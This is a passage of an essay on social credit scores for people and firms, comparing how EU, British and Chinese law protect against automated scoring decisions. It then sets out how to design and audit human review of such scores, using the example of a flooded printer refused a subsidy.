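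His limits also point to where a human should decide from the start. When an authority determines that a debtor could pay but refuses to, or that a firm deliberately hid its accounts, it is assigning blame. A court should hear the debtor before reaching that conclusion, and an appeal afterwards is a poor substitute. Software can reasonably predict which of a thousand firms to inspect next week, because that prediction doesn't assign blame.

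### Scores as a guard against favours

Scores may also limit corruption, which is part of their appeal to the Chinese leadership. An official who has to follow the score can't sell approvals. The printer who filed late because of a flood might lose her exception, but the mayor's nephew, who filed late because he was on holiday, couldn't get one by claiming that he had been flooded too.

This is true of the last official in the process, but a score can move corruption to an earlier stage, where other people enter the records and set the weights. It can also make bribes larger. Suppose a clerk at the market regulator can change the printer's filing date from July 21 to June 29. When the bureau official had discretion, a false date might have helped the printer get one subsidy. Once the grade also affects her loan and her chance of an inspection, the same false date is worth more to her, so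 the clerk can ask for a larger bribe.

The people who set the weights have even more power, and their choices may favour some firms without any bribery. For example, points for government awards help firms that know how to win them, which may partly explain why politically connected firms in Zhejiang score slightly higher.

Huq suggests that reasons fixed in code may be harder to manipulate later than those behind a court's judgment. That may be true of the formula, but fixing the formula in code doesn't protect the data it uses. Huq also says that agencies can have financial incentives to keep badly flawed records, or at least not to correct them. For example, an agency that gains from refusing claims has little reason to look for the errors that led to its refusals.

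Still, a score can make favouritism easier to detect. A changed date can leave a trace in a database, and anyone can read a published table, while a conversation between an official and his cousin leaves no record. It is therefore plausible that scores restrain favouritism where the weights are public, the system logs every change to a record, and somebody outside the agency checks the logs. Without these conditions, a score may only make favours harder to see. Restraining favouritism does not require a ban on exceptions. If the official who excuses the printer has to publish the excuse and the evidence for it, the mayor's nephew will find it risky to make a false claim of flooding.

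### People and companies

The arguments carry different weight for a person and for a company.

| Argument | A resident with a low score | A limited company with a C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptions to general rules | Strong | Strong, since rules misfire for companies too |
| Reasons and a chance to answer | Strong | Strong |
| The record replacing the person | Strong | Weak, except for the people behind the company |
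| Responsibility | Strong | Strong |
| Legitimacy | Strong | Fairly strong, especially for small firms |
| Narrowing of civic virtue | Possible | Weak, since only its managers and staff have virtues |

The differences between people and companies come mainly from dignity. In an extreme example that Huq recounts, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down part of a 2004 law that let the authorities shoot down a hijacked aircraft in certain circumstances, because it would have treated people as objects. Nobody can wrong a printing company in that way. The company exists because someone registered it, so it is not odd for an authority to know it mainly through its records.

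Dignity is not always a reason for a human decision, even when the decision is about a person rather than a company. Huq points out that a stranger who hurries through someone's failings can be more humiliating than a machine, and that welfare claimants might feel less shame with an automated system. Some people will want to explain themselves face to face and others will want to avoid it, which suggests that a person with a low score should be able to choose between the two. A company feels no shame, so it loses only time and money by attending a hearing.

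One argument does not depend on dignity and applies fully to companies. A government may use its power over someone only where the law allows it, and this limit means little if the government alone judges whether it has stayed within the law. Somebody independent must therefore be able to check whether it has. Chiao discusses a version of this argument in which courts check case by case. He replies that other institutions might do this as well, and that a sufficiently reliable speed camera could protect drivers from arbitrary fines without a judge hearing each case.

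The camera measures exactly what the law forbids, since a driver doing 70 in a 50 zone has broken the limit. A C doesn't measure anything like that, because no law makes a firm unfit for a subsidy if it files late after a flood. If the bureau treats the C as conclusive, it is applying a condition that no lawmaker adopted, and the printer needs an independent body that can tell the bureau to stop. A multinational would have the same claim. This supports an appeal outside the bureau, but not having a human make the first decision.

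Small firms complicate the distinction because their owners bear most of the losses. If the printer's company closes, she may lose her savings and her eight employees may lose their jobs. Her own credit standing can also count in the company's evaluation, so its troubles and hers can become hard to separate. Blacklists can also affect families. Cheung and Chen note that the courts' rules barred the children of listed debtors from expensive private schools, although the children owed nothing. To judge whether dignity is at stake, an authority should therefore consider who will suffer from the decision, not only the person or firm named in the record.

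## What the law requires of human review

Data protection laws in the European Union, Britain and China give living people, but not companies, some right to human attention when software has judged them. The printer whose annual report was late because of a flood would therefore have more legal rights against a score if she had never set up a company. A limited company with the same C score has to rely on administrative law, the rules on how officials may use their powers.

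To compare these laws, suppose first that the printer trades in her own name and that software calculates her C from her records. An official at the industry bureau sees the C and clicks "refuse" without opening her letter about the flood. The bureau has refused 97 of its last 100 applicants with a C.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when there is a decision, it rests "solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects for the person or affects them to a similar degree. A decision printed when an official clicks a button seems to fall outside Article 22, because the click means the process was not solely automated.

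Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, human involvement in a decision counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If an official routinely applies a profile without influencing the result, the decision still counts as automated.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had turned down a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told OQ her score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

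The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a poor score. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

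The legal website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that it was far from obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Whether a score is a decision is therefore partly a question of fact. The same score could be a decision if the bank receiving it follows it almost automatically, but only information if the bank asks for payslips and makes up its own mind.

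The judges set no percentage at which a recipient starts to draw "strongly" on a score. The bureau's 97 refusals would help the printer's case but would not prove it, because the bureau might have had other reasons to refuse most of those applicants. Her case would be stronger if she showed that officials refused C applicants without opening their files.

The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, although the article is worded as a "right". There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or the person has explicitly consented. Under each exception, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Governments will mostly need the second exception, so a bureau that decides by grades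 alone needs a law that permits this. The CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

### Whether an adviser's final say is enough

Two weeks later, Austria's supreme administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied this reasoning to a public body in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The Austrian employment service had developed software that estimated each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sorted people into groups accordingly. The groups helped determine what support people received, much as in Poland. The data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, but a lower court sided with the employment service, partly because its advisers made the final decision.

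The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It noted that the bank in the SCHUFA case had also had the final say. The employment service had trained its advisers and told them not to accept the estimate unquestioningly. This might show that they did not rely on the estimate alone, but the estimate could still have largely determined the result. The judges sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else the advisers considered and how much weight they gave it.

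The lower court ruled for the employment service again on September 1, 2025. It found that advisers kept full authority to decide and could use additional information to override the software, according to *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions. Eurofound suggests that the ruling supports continued use of the tool, but VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the service had already had to delete the data and that the project is over.

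The second ruling is a weak precedent if it rests only on what advisers were allowed to do. Polish clerks were also free to change the computer's recommendation but rarely did. A court that looked only at their powers would treat the decisions as human. If, like the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, it considered how much anything besides the score had counted, it would probably find that the software had made most of them.

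### What an explanation must contain

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

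The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had "actually applied" to her data. The agency has to make the explanation short and clear enough for her to contest the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard. For a credit profile, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

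For the printer, this means a link to the scoring table would probably not be enough. The grading department could write: "You have 580 points. You lost 30 points because your report was late. Without that deduction you would have 610, which is a B." She would then know that arguing about the flood could raise her grade. If the explanation showed that she would have had only 590 points even with the report on time, she would know that the flood made no difference to her grade.

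An agency cannot avoid these requirements by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the agency's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would reveal a business secret.

The right to an explanation has a limit. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and a poor score could lead its software to refuse payment by instalments or invoice. A lower court had held that this possibility entitled him to an explanation. The higher court disagreed in June 2026 because nobody had established that the score led to a particular decision about him. The printer could meet this requirement because she has received a refusal, but it would be harder for someone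 who has only found a C beside their name on a website.

The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including a revised Article 22. In its *Newsletter Nr. 03/25* (2025), the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde) expected governments and the European Parliament to negotiate over the package for at least two to three years.

### The European ban on social scoring

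The EU's AI Act bans some social scoring outright. The ban, in Article 5(1)(c), has applied since February 2, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that its conditions are cumulative, so a practice that fails any one of them is outside the ban. In outline, the conditions are:

1. Somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
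3. The resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment that is in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The third condition addresses one of the main objections to joint punishment, that a record from one part of life causes trouble in another. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* gives the example of a welfare agency that scores people using unrelated personal data such as their origin or race. If all three conditions are met, such scoring is illegal however carefully an official reviews the result.

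But the ban would miss much of China's social credit system, even though people often describe it as a ban on such systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Hebei's points table is a set of such rules. A model that learned its weights from past cases could be covered, so the same C might be legal or illegal depending on how the authority set the points. This seems a poor basis for the distinction, because the printer suffers the same loss either way.

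According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban does not in principle cover scores for legal entities. It may apply if a company's score combines assessments of individual people's behaviour and directly affects those people, such as the company's employees. A Chinese grade that counts the credit standing of a firm's directors comes closer to this exception than one based only on the firm's own fines. The guidelines are not binding, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) notes, so a court could read the ban differently.

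Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of AI systems that are legal but "high-risk". The developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the Act mentions by name), and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

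Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns what human overseers are able to do, and does not generally require a person to review every case. A system could therefore comply even if its overseers hardly ever changed a result. The Act's high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential public assistance, but a grant for a printing press probably doesn't count as such assistance. Amendments in force since July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for systems on that list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

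### Britain's definition of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

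Under the words "in the taking of the decision", a person who hears the printer's appeal in October doesn't count as involved in the September refusal. The bureau therefore can't use the appeal to show that a human took the original decision. The official who clicked "refuse" was present when the decision was made, but did nothing more than click.

The Act does not specify how long reviewers must spend or which documents they must read for their involvement to be meaningful, though it lets ministers define particular cases by regulation. Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, predates the Act but is more concrete. Under it, reviewers should weigh the recommendation and have the authority to reject it, and they should look at all the available data and consider other factors. The official fails this test because he leaves the letter unopened. He would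 have passed if he had read it, telephoned her and then refused because she had no customers for the new press.

Britain has also relaxed the rules for decisions that fail the test. Automated decisions with significant effects are now generally lawful as long as the organisation provides safeguards, with stricter limits where it uses sensitive data, such as health or religion. The organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The printer could therefore demand that somebody read her letter, but she could not object merely because software had decided first. In the EU, the bureau would first need a law authorising the automated decision.

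### What Chinese law gives individuals

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar provision in Article 24. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. If such a decision has a major effect on a person's rights and interests, the person may ask for an explanation and may refuse the decision if it was made only by automated means. The law's definition of automated decision-making expressly includes evaluating a person's credit.

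The word "only" limits the right to refuse but not the right to an explanation, so the printer has a good argument for an explanation even though an official clicked the button. If she demands a new decision, the bureau can point to the official, and the law has no definition of meaningful involvement that she could use to argue that he did nothing. The right to refuse also helps only people who know about it and use it, unlike the European prohibition.

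Article 24 applies to government as well as business. Under Article 33, the law covers state bodies except where its special section on them provides otherwise, and that section contains no exemption from Article 24. State bodies must also stay within their legal powers and use no more personal information than their duties require.

Enforcement is less independent than in Europe. If a state body breaks the law, a higher body or the department responsible for data protection orders it to fix the problem. People can sue when an organisation rejects their request, but a printer who hopes for other grants may not want to sue the bureau that awards them.

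Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law requires review before an automatic record can be used as evidence for a penalty. An authority that records a violation with automatic equipment, such as a speed camera or a pollution sensor, must check that the record is true, clear, complete and accurate. It must also promptly inform the party and make it easy for them to look up the record and respond.

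This rule protects companies as well as people. If a sensor had detected the manufacturer's burst pipe, the environmental authority would have had to check the reading before imposing a fine. It might have found that the sensor was faulty or belonged to the factory next door. But the rule covers only the evidence for the penalty. It does not require anybody to consider whether a valid fine should lower the firm's grade or cost it a subsidy. The article also requires the authority to check the evidence but does not require a human to do it, so an authority might argue that a second program is enough.

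### The printer applies in her own name

If each of these laws applied to the printer's refusal, the results would probably be as follows.

| Law | Would it help her? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably | The C seems to have determined the refusal, and losing the grant could seriously affect her |
| AI Act, ban on social scoring | Probably not | A points table written by people is not an AI system |
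| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not | The table is not AI, and a press is not essential public assistance |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Probably | The official considered nothing except the C |
| China's Article 24 | Partly | She can seek an explanation, but the bureau will say that an official decided |
| China's Article 41 | No | No automatic equipment supplied evidence for a penalty |

Her strongest claims could still fail on significance. Losing a grant of 300,000 yuan may put a small printing firm out of business, while missing a discount of 300 yuan would hardly count. A court would also ask whether she would have received the grant with a B, since the C did her little harm if the money had run out before the bureau reached her application.

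Winning on these points would not by itself get her the press. The European and British rules entitle her to have a person hear her case, but that person may decide that she should have filed her report in May, before the river rose. The rules for reports and subsidies determine whether a flood excuses a late report, and data protection law does not change those rules.

### The same refusal when a company applies

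If the applicant is the printer's limited company, the records, the C and the unopened letter are the same, but her claims under the GDPR, the British Act and China's Article 24 largely disappear, because all three protect information about natural persons. This is a large gap in China, where the State Council's 2026 plan is about grading enterprises.

The gap has some exceptions. In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), a case about publishing the names of recipients of farm subsidies, the CJEU held that a company can claim the EU's fundamental right to data protection if its official name identifies a person. Information about the printer herself is also still personal data when it goes into her company's grade. If the grade fell because a database wrongly listed her as a debtor, she could have that entry corrected, but she could not use the same right to challenge the points her company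 lost for its late report.

The company can turn to administrative law, which suits its complaint fairly well in some places. British courts do not let officials "fetter" their discretion, meaning that an official with a power to choose may not apply a policy so rigidly that no choice remains. In the leading case, British Oxygen wanted a grant for gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, on which it had spent more than £4 million, but the government had a policy of giving no grants for items under £25. In 1970 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that officials could have such a policy if they were willing to listen to anyone with something new to say, and British Oxygen lost because the officials had done so.

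The flooded company would have a better case than British Oxygen had, because nobody opened the company's letter. Administrative law protects the company more directly here than data protection law protects the printer, because the company doesn't have to show that anything was automated. Its case would be the same whether software or a clerk had produced the C.

EU law offers companies something similar in a narrower field. When national authorities apply EU law, for instance to hand out EU funds, they must respect the right of people and companies to be heard before a decision that harms their interests. For a purely national grant, a company's rights depend on its own country's administrative law.

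In China, the company might argue that the C is a penalty. The Administrative Penalty Law defines a penalty as punishing a violation by reducing a party's rights or adding to its duties, and authorities must hear the party's defence before they impose one. If the lower grade counted as a penalty, the authorities would have had to hear the company's explanation about the flood before giving it a C. But the government would reply that a grade is an assessment, and that under the national list of sanctions, limits on preferential policies don't take away any rights.

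The company can also sue under the Administrative Litigation Law, but a 2018 judicial interpretation stops courts from hearing cases about preparatory steps or acts with no real effect on a party's rights and duties. If the company challenges only the grade, the department that issued the C can argue, much as SCHUFA did, that it only supplied information and that the bureau made the decision. The CJEU rejected this kind of argument for people's credit scores, but Chinese courts have no equivalent rule for companies' grades. The 2026 plan is also too recent for them to have settled how its grades fit into the older law.

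Suing over the refused subsidy looks more promising, because the refusal has an obvious effect. A court can cancel a decision if, among other grounds, the authority misapplied the law, followed the wrong procedure, abused its power or acted in an "obviously improper" way. The company could argue that a bureau that refuses everyone with a C has turned the plan's "reference" into a rule. The 97 refusals would also be useful evidence here.

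The bureau can reasonably reply that it had money for only 40 presses and more than 40 applicants with an A or a B, so choosing by grade was a fair way to divide the money. Judges are usually reluctant to redo that sort of choice. The company would have a stronger case if the subsidy rules listed the conditions for a grant and did not mention grades.

The company can ask the court hearing its suit over the refusal to examine the provincial scoring table as well, if the bureau relied on the table and it ranks below formal government regulations. The court may decline to apply a table that conflicts with higher law. The court cannot review the State Council's plan this way, because the procedure covers only documents issued by ministries and local governments. A court normally has six months to decide a case at first instance, and the year's subsidies may be gone by then.

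For a Chinese company, the gap is smaller for explanations. Even without a right like the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the company can work out that its late report took 30 points off its score, because departments must publish their grading rules. Objections and credit repair mainly concern the record rather than the reason behind it. China has no general statute on administrative procedure that would oblige every bureau to hear an applicant before refusing a subsidy. Unless the rules for the subsidy provide for a hearing, the company may have to go to court to get someone to consider the flood.

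## How to build a review that can change the outcome

A law can entitle the printer to a human reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer can help her. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that call for a person to oversee a government algorithm. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input.

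Green sees two flaws in these policies. The first is that, as the evidence suggests, people can't supervise the systems as the policies expect. The second is that a promise of human oversight makes flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt them more readily. When a score is wrong, the company that sold it can point out that an official had the final say, and the agency can blame the official. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges use a commercial risk score in sentencing, although the company kept its formula secret. The court allowed this partly because judges were free to disagree with the score, but that freedom protects defendants only if judges can tell when the score is wrong.

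Suppose the industry bureau learns that 30 per cent of its C grades point to the wrong decision. If nobody reviewed the grades, the director would probably have to fix the scoring table or stop using it. With reviewers in place, the director can keep the table and promise that the reviewers will catch the mistakes. If they catch one mistake in ten, 27 per cent of the C firms still get the wrong decision.

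Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Under this proposal, the bureau would have to state what a C predicts and test its reviewers on sample files before any firm lost a subsidy. Public review would be harder to carry over to China, where ministries invite comments on drafts but commenters can't block them.

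One objection is that officials who decide without a score never have to pass such a test. If they are wrong 35 per cent of the time, a score that is wrong 30 per cent of the time is an improvement, and a long approval process would delay that improvement. The bureau should therefore compare the score's error rate with that of its own officials and not require the score to be perfect.

### A trial in which people improved on the score

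The best evidence against Green's first flaw comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in an American county, with a sample of 4,681. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers decided which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years, but they were free to ignore it.

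Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups. This result is more convincing because it comes from hospital records, which the social workers did not produce. The teams also did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort on family history and drew their attention to what had changed at home.

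The county could not legally let the score decide alone, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how well it would have done. They conclude that the teams with the score probably did better than the score would have done alone, though this evidence is weaker than the comparison between the two groups. The teams also knew what the caller had alleged, which the score did not include, and they discussed each case together. An official who sees only a firm's name and its C grade has neither advantage.

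Other evidence supports Green. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers do not yet understand what makes oversight effective, which is a good reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

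### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS adopts four general conditions from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, freedom to act and intentions that fit the role. Reviews of credit grades need more specific arrangements to meet these conditions.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority to depart from the grade | The reviewer sees a mistake but has to leave it | Indirect: the social workers had it, but the trial did not vary it |
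| Access to the underlying records | The reviewer has nothing to check the grade against | Indirect but fairly strong |
| Reasons written before the score appears | The grade colours how the reviewer reads the file | Partly tested, for independent judgements but not written reasons |
| Enough time | The reviewer accepts the grade to clear the queue | Research on time pressure, but no tested minimum for credit files |
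| Protection for good-faith overrides | The reviewer follows a grade that is probably wrong | Proposed |
| Independence from the body that made the finding | An authority defends its own decision | Proposed |
| Suspension of serious consequences | The firm wins after the damage is done | Proposed |

Officials need the authority to overrule a score in practice as well as in the rules. Polish clerks had the legal power to change a jobseeker's profile, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. A bureau could guard against this by letting the official approve a C-rated firm without a manager's signature. However, authority alone does not guarantee better decisions. The American bail judges could overrule their algorithm for any reason, and they mostly did worse than it.

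The reviewer also needs the original penalty decision, any proof of repair, the firm's explanation and the number of points deducted for each record. Staff in Allegheny County could catch wrong scores because they could look up the family's records themselves. If reviewers have to request the manufacturer's penalty decision in writing and wait two weeks for it, few will learn about the pipe.

An office can also hide the grade until the reviewer has read the file and written a provisional decision with reasons. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a related method, in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. Berger and colleagues recombined more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer and fake reviews. The method was 4.45 percentage points more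 accurate than showing people the AI's advice first.

But the method was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47 per cent of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of such cases. The method still did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time and the second person confirmed many more of its correct answers. A bureau that mainly wants reviewers to catch wrong grades might therefore be disappointed. It could try showing the first reviewer's written reasons to the second, but Berger and colleagues did not test that.

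How much time a reviewer needs depends on the work. The social workers decided within minutes, but they split the searching among the team. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients debt notices based on mismatched income data, many employees processed notices without proper review. According to the EDPS, this was partly because targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each shift. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on checking software, goes further and argues that if a competent reviewer needs longer than the process allows, the case shouldn't be in the review queue, and the machine should act only within limits that people set beforehand. A bureau whose reviewers lack the time could openly let the grade decide small matters,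 such as who gets a faster reply, and keep it out of large ones.

A bureau could protect good-faith overrides by promising not to punish an official who recorded the evidence and had no personal interest in the firm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends that overriding not harm an official's career in offices that measure how many cases people process. The bureau should also ask for a sentence of reasons when the official follows the grade. Otherwise agreeing stays easier than disagreeing, as it was in Poland, and officials are still blamed mainly for overrides.

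An office other than the environmental authority should hear any objection about the manufacturer's new pipe, so that the review is independent. That office may know less about pipes, so it should be able to ask an engineer. The EDPS checklist proposes that more than one person independently check decisions with legal effects. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors, and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent. But if both work from the same incomplete file, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

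A ban on bidding for public contracts can wait until the review ends. A refused subsidy leaves nothing to suspend, but a bureau with money for 40 presses could hold back two grants until it has heard the appeals. Some penalties have to take effect at once, such as closing a food factory that is poisoning its customers. The review also has to be quick, because if it took a year, even a firm with no case would have a reason to appeal its ban to delay it.

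### Ten reviewers or fifty-eight

Suppose a regulator classes 186,000 firms as high-risk and wants somebody to review each of them once a year. The number of full-time staff it needs is:

staff = (number of cases × minutes per case) / (60 × working hours per year)

At 30 minutes each, the reviews take 93,000 hours. If a full-time employee has 1,600 hours a year for this work, the regulator needs about 58 people. At five minutes each, the reviews take 15,500 hours and about 10 people.

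Despite the attractive saving, five minutes may be only enough time to open the file and confirm that the grade matches the firm's name. The regulator would then be paying ten people to make the grades look reviewed. It could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same sample of files with known mistakes, allowing one group five minutes per file and the other 30.

A second reviewer adds to the cost. Berger and colleagues found that the person and the AI disagreed enough to need a tiebreaker in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. At those rates, the regulator would need another 13 to 28 people if each review took half an hour.

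These figures assume that work arrives evenly. If the regulator issued all its grades in one month, 58 people would need about twelve months to get through them, and some firms would wait that long. To finish in three months, the regulator would need more than 230 people.

### Which cases to review

The regulator doesn't have to review everything. The table compares four policies for the same 186,000 firms, assuming that 3 per cent face a severe consequence, 5 per cent contest their grade, and reviewers spend two hours on each of those cases.

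| Cases reviewed | Reviews a year | Time for each | Staff | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every case | 186,000 | 30 minutes | 58 | Spends most of its time on undisputed grades |
| Severe consequences | 5,580 | 2 hours | 7 | Misses small losses that add up |
| Contested cases | 9,300 | 2 hours | 12 | Misses firms that don't appeal |
| Random sample | 2,000 | 1 hour | 1 | Helps few firms directly |

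About 20 people, roughly a third of the staff needed to review every case, could run all but the first together. The firms with the most to lose would also get four times as much time.

Reviewing severe cases by default protects people who would never appeal. It also corrects a common imbalance, in which low scorers get less attention than high scorers. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, describes a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score. A bureau could easily do the same by reading the business plans of firms rated A and rejecting firms rated C without reading theirs. Severity should be judged by the effect on the firm, so losing a large grant should count as severe.

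People who contest a decision bring information that no reviewer would think to look for. Only the printer can tell the regulator that her office flooded on June 27. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting the person it affects. Appeals start with that person. They may also matter more to people than oversight they never see. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. This finding is about perceived fairness and doesn't show whether appeals reach the right result.

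A random sample helps the regulator more than it helps firms, since each firm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being selected. If 5 per cent of grades are wrong, a sample of 2,000 will normally estimate that share to within about one percentage point. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent of decision logs as an example sampling rate. Here, that would mean about 12 people reviewing 18,600 files to narrow the margin to 0.3 points, which is probably not worth the money.

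The sample should also include firms with good grades. Firms don't appeal against grades that are too high, so a regulator that learned only from complaints would miss the mistakes that favoured them. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight. It examines many cases in order to change the system, whereas a real-time reviewer corrects one result.

### Checking the reviewers

Managers who want to know whether a review works usually start with the override rate, because a computer can count overrides. With e, h and f as in the accuracy condition (the shares of scores that are wrong, of wrong scores corrected and of right scores overturned), the override rate is:

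r = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Very different offices can have the same r.

| Per 10,000 cases | Accurate score, attentive reviewers | Poor score, inattentive reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong scores | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrong scores corrected | 90 | 100 |
| Right scores overturned | 10 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong decisions left | 20 | 1,900 |

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero is not reviewing it. That is a fair inference over thousands of cases, but it can be unfair to a careful reviewer who has handled only a few. If half a per cent of grades are wrong, there is about a 61 per cent chance that 100 files contain no wrong grade.

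An auditor can tell the two offices in the table apart by slipping 100 files with deliberately wrong grades into each queue, for instance by adding another firm's fine or deleting a completed repair. The attentive reviewers catch about 90 of them and the inattentive ones about five. If nearly all of the real overrides are correct, the auditor can estimate how often the score is wrong by dividing the override rate, r, by the catch rate, h. This gives about 1 per cent in the first office and 20 per cent in the second. The second estimate is rough, because reviewers who catch five of 100 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from 2 to 11 per cent, which would put the score's error rate between 9 and 50 per cent.

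The auditor has to remove the planted files before they affect a real firm, and reviewers may be more careful if they know a test is under way. The test also covers only the mistakes somebody thought to plant. It works well for a wrong fine, but not for a disputed classification like that of the burst pipe.

To judge the overrides, the bureau has to compare the C firms its officials approved with the ones they refused. Suppose 90 of 100 approved firms spent the money as agreed. The bureau could pick 40 of the refused firms by lottery and give them the subsidy anyway. If 35 of those firms spent the money properly, the officials were poor at telling good firms from bad. If only 12 did, the overrides were well chosen. The lottery costs money, but no firm is worse off for being in it if the bureau funds the extra grants separately.

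Auditors should also measure how much the grade influences reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI that gives a recommendation with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. The recommendations changed how much evidence people needed before they said yes, even among experts, and the usual measures of performance and reliance did not reveal it. An auditor could test for a similar effect by giving two groups of officials the same complete files, including the records behind the grade, but showing the grade to only one group. If officials approve 60 per cent of the firms without seeing the C and 35 per cent when they see it, the grade itself is changing decisions.

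Testing whether reviewers catch errors takes more work than a checklist. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare the two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* A checklist can confirm that reviewers have had training and that an override button exists, but an office can pass it while its reviewers miss most errors. Tests need experts to run them, and the results may not apply to another office or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a test where the checklist leaves doubt. For credit grades, an office could use the checklist every year and test reviewers with planted errors whenever the scoring table or the review staff changes substantially.

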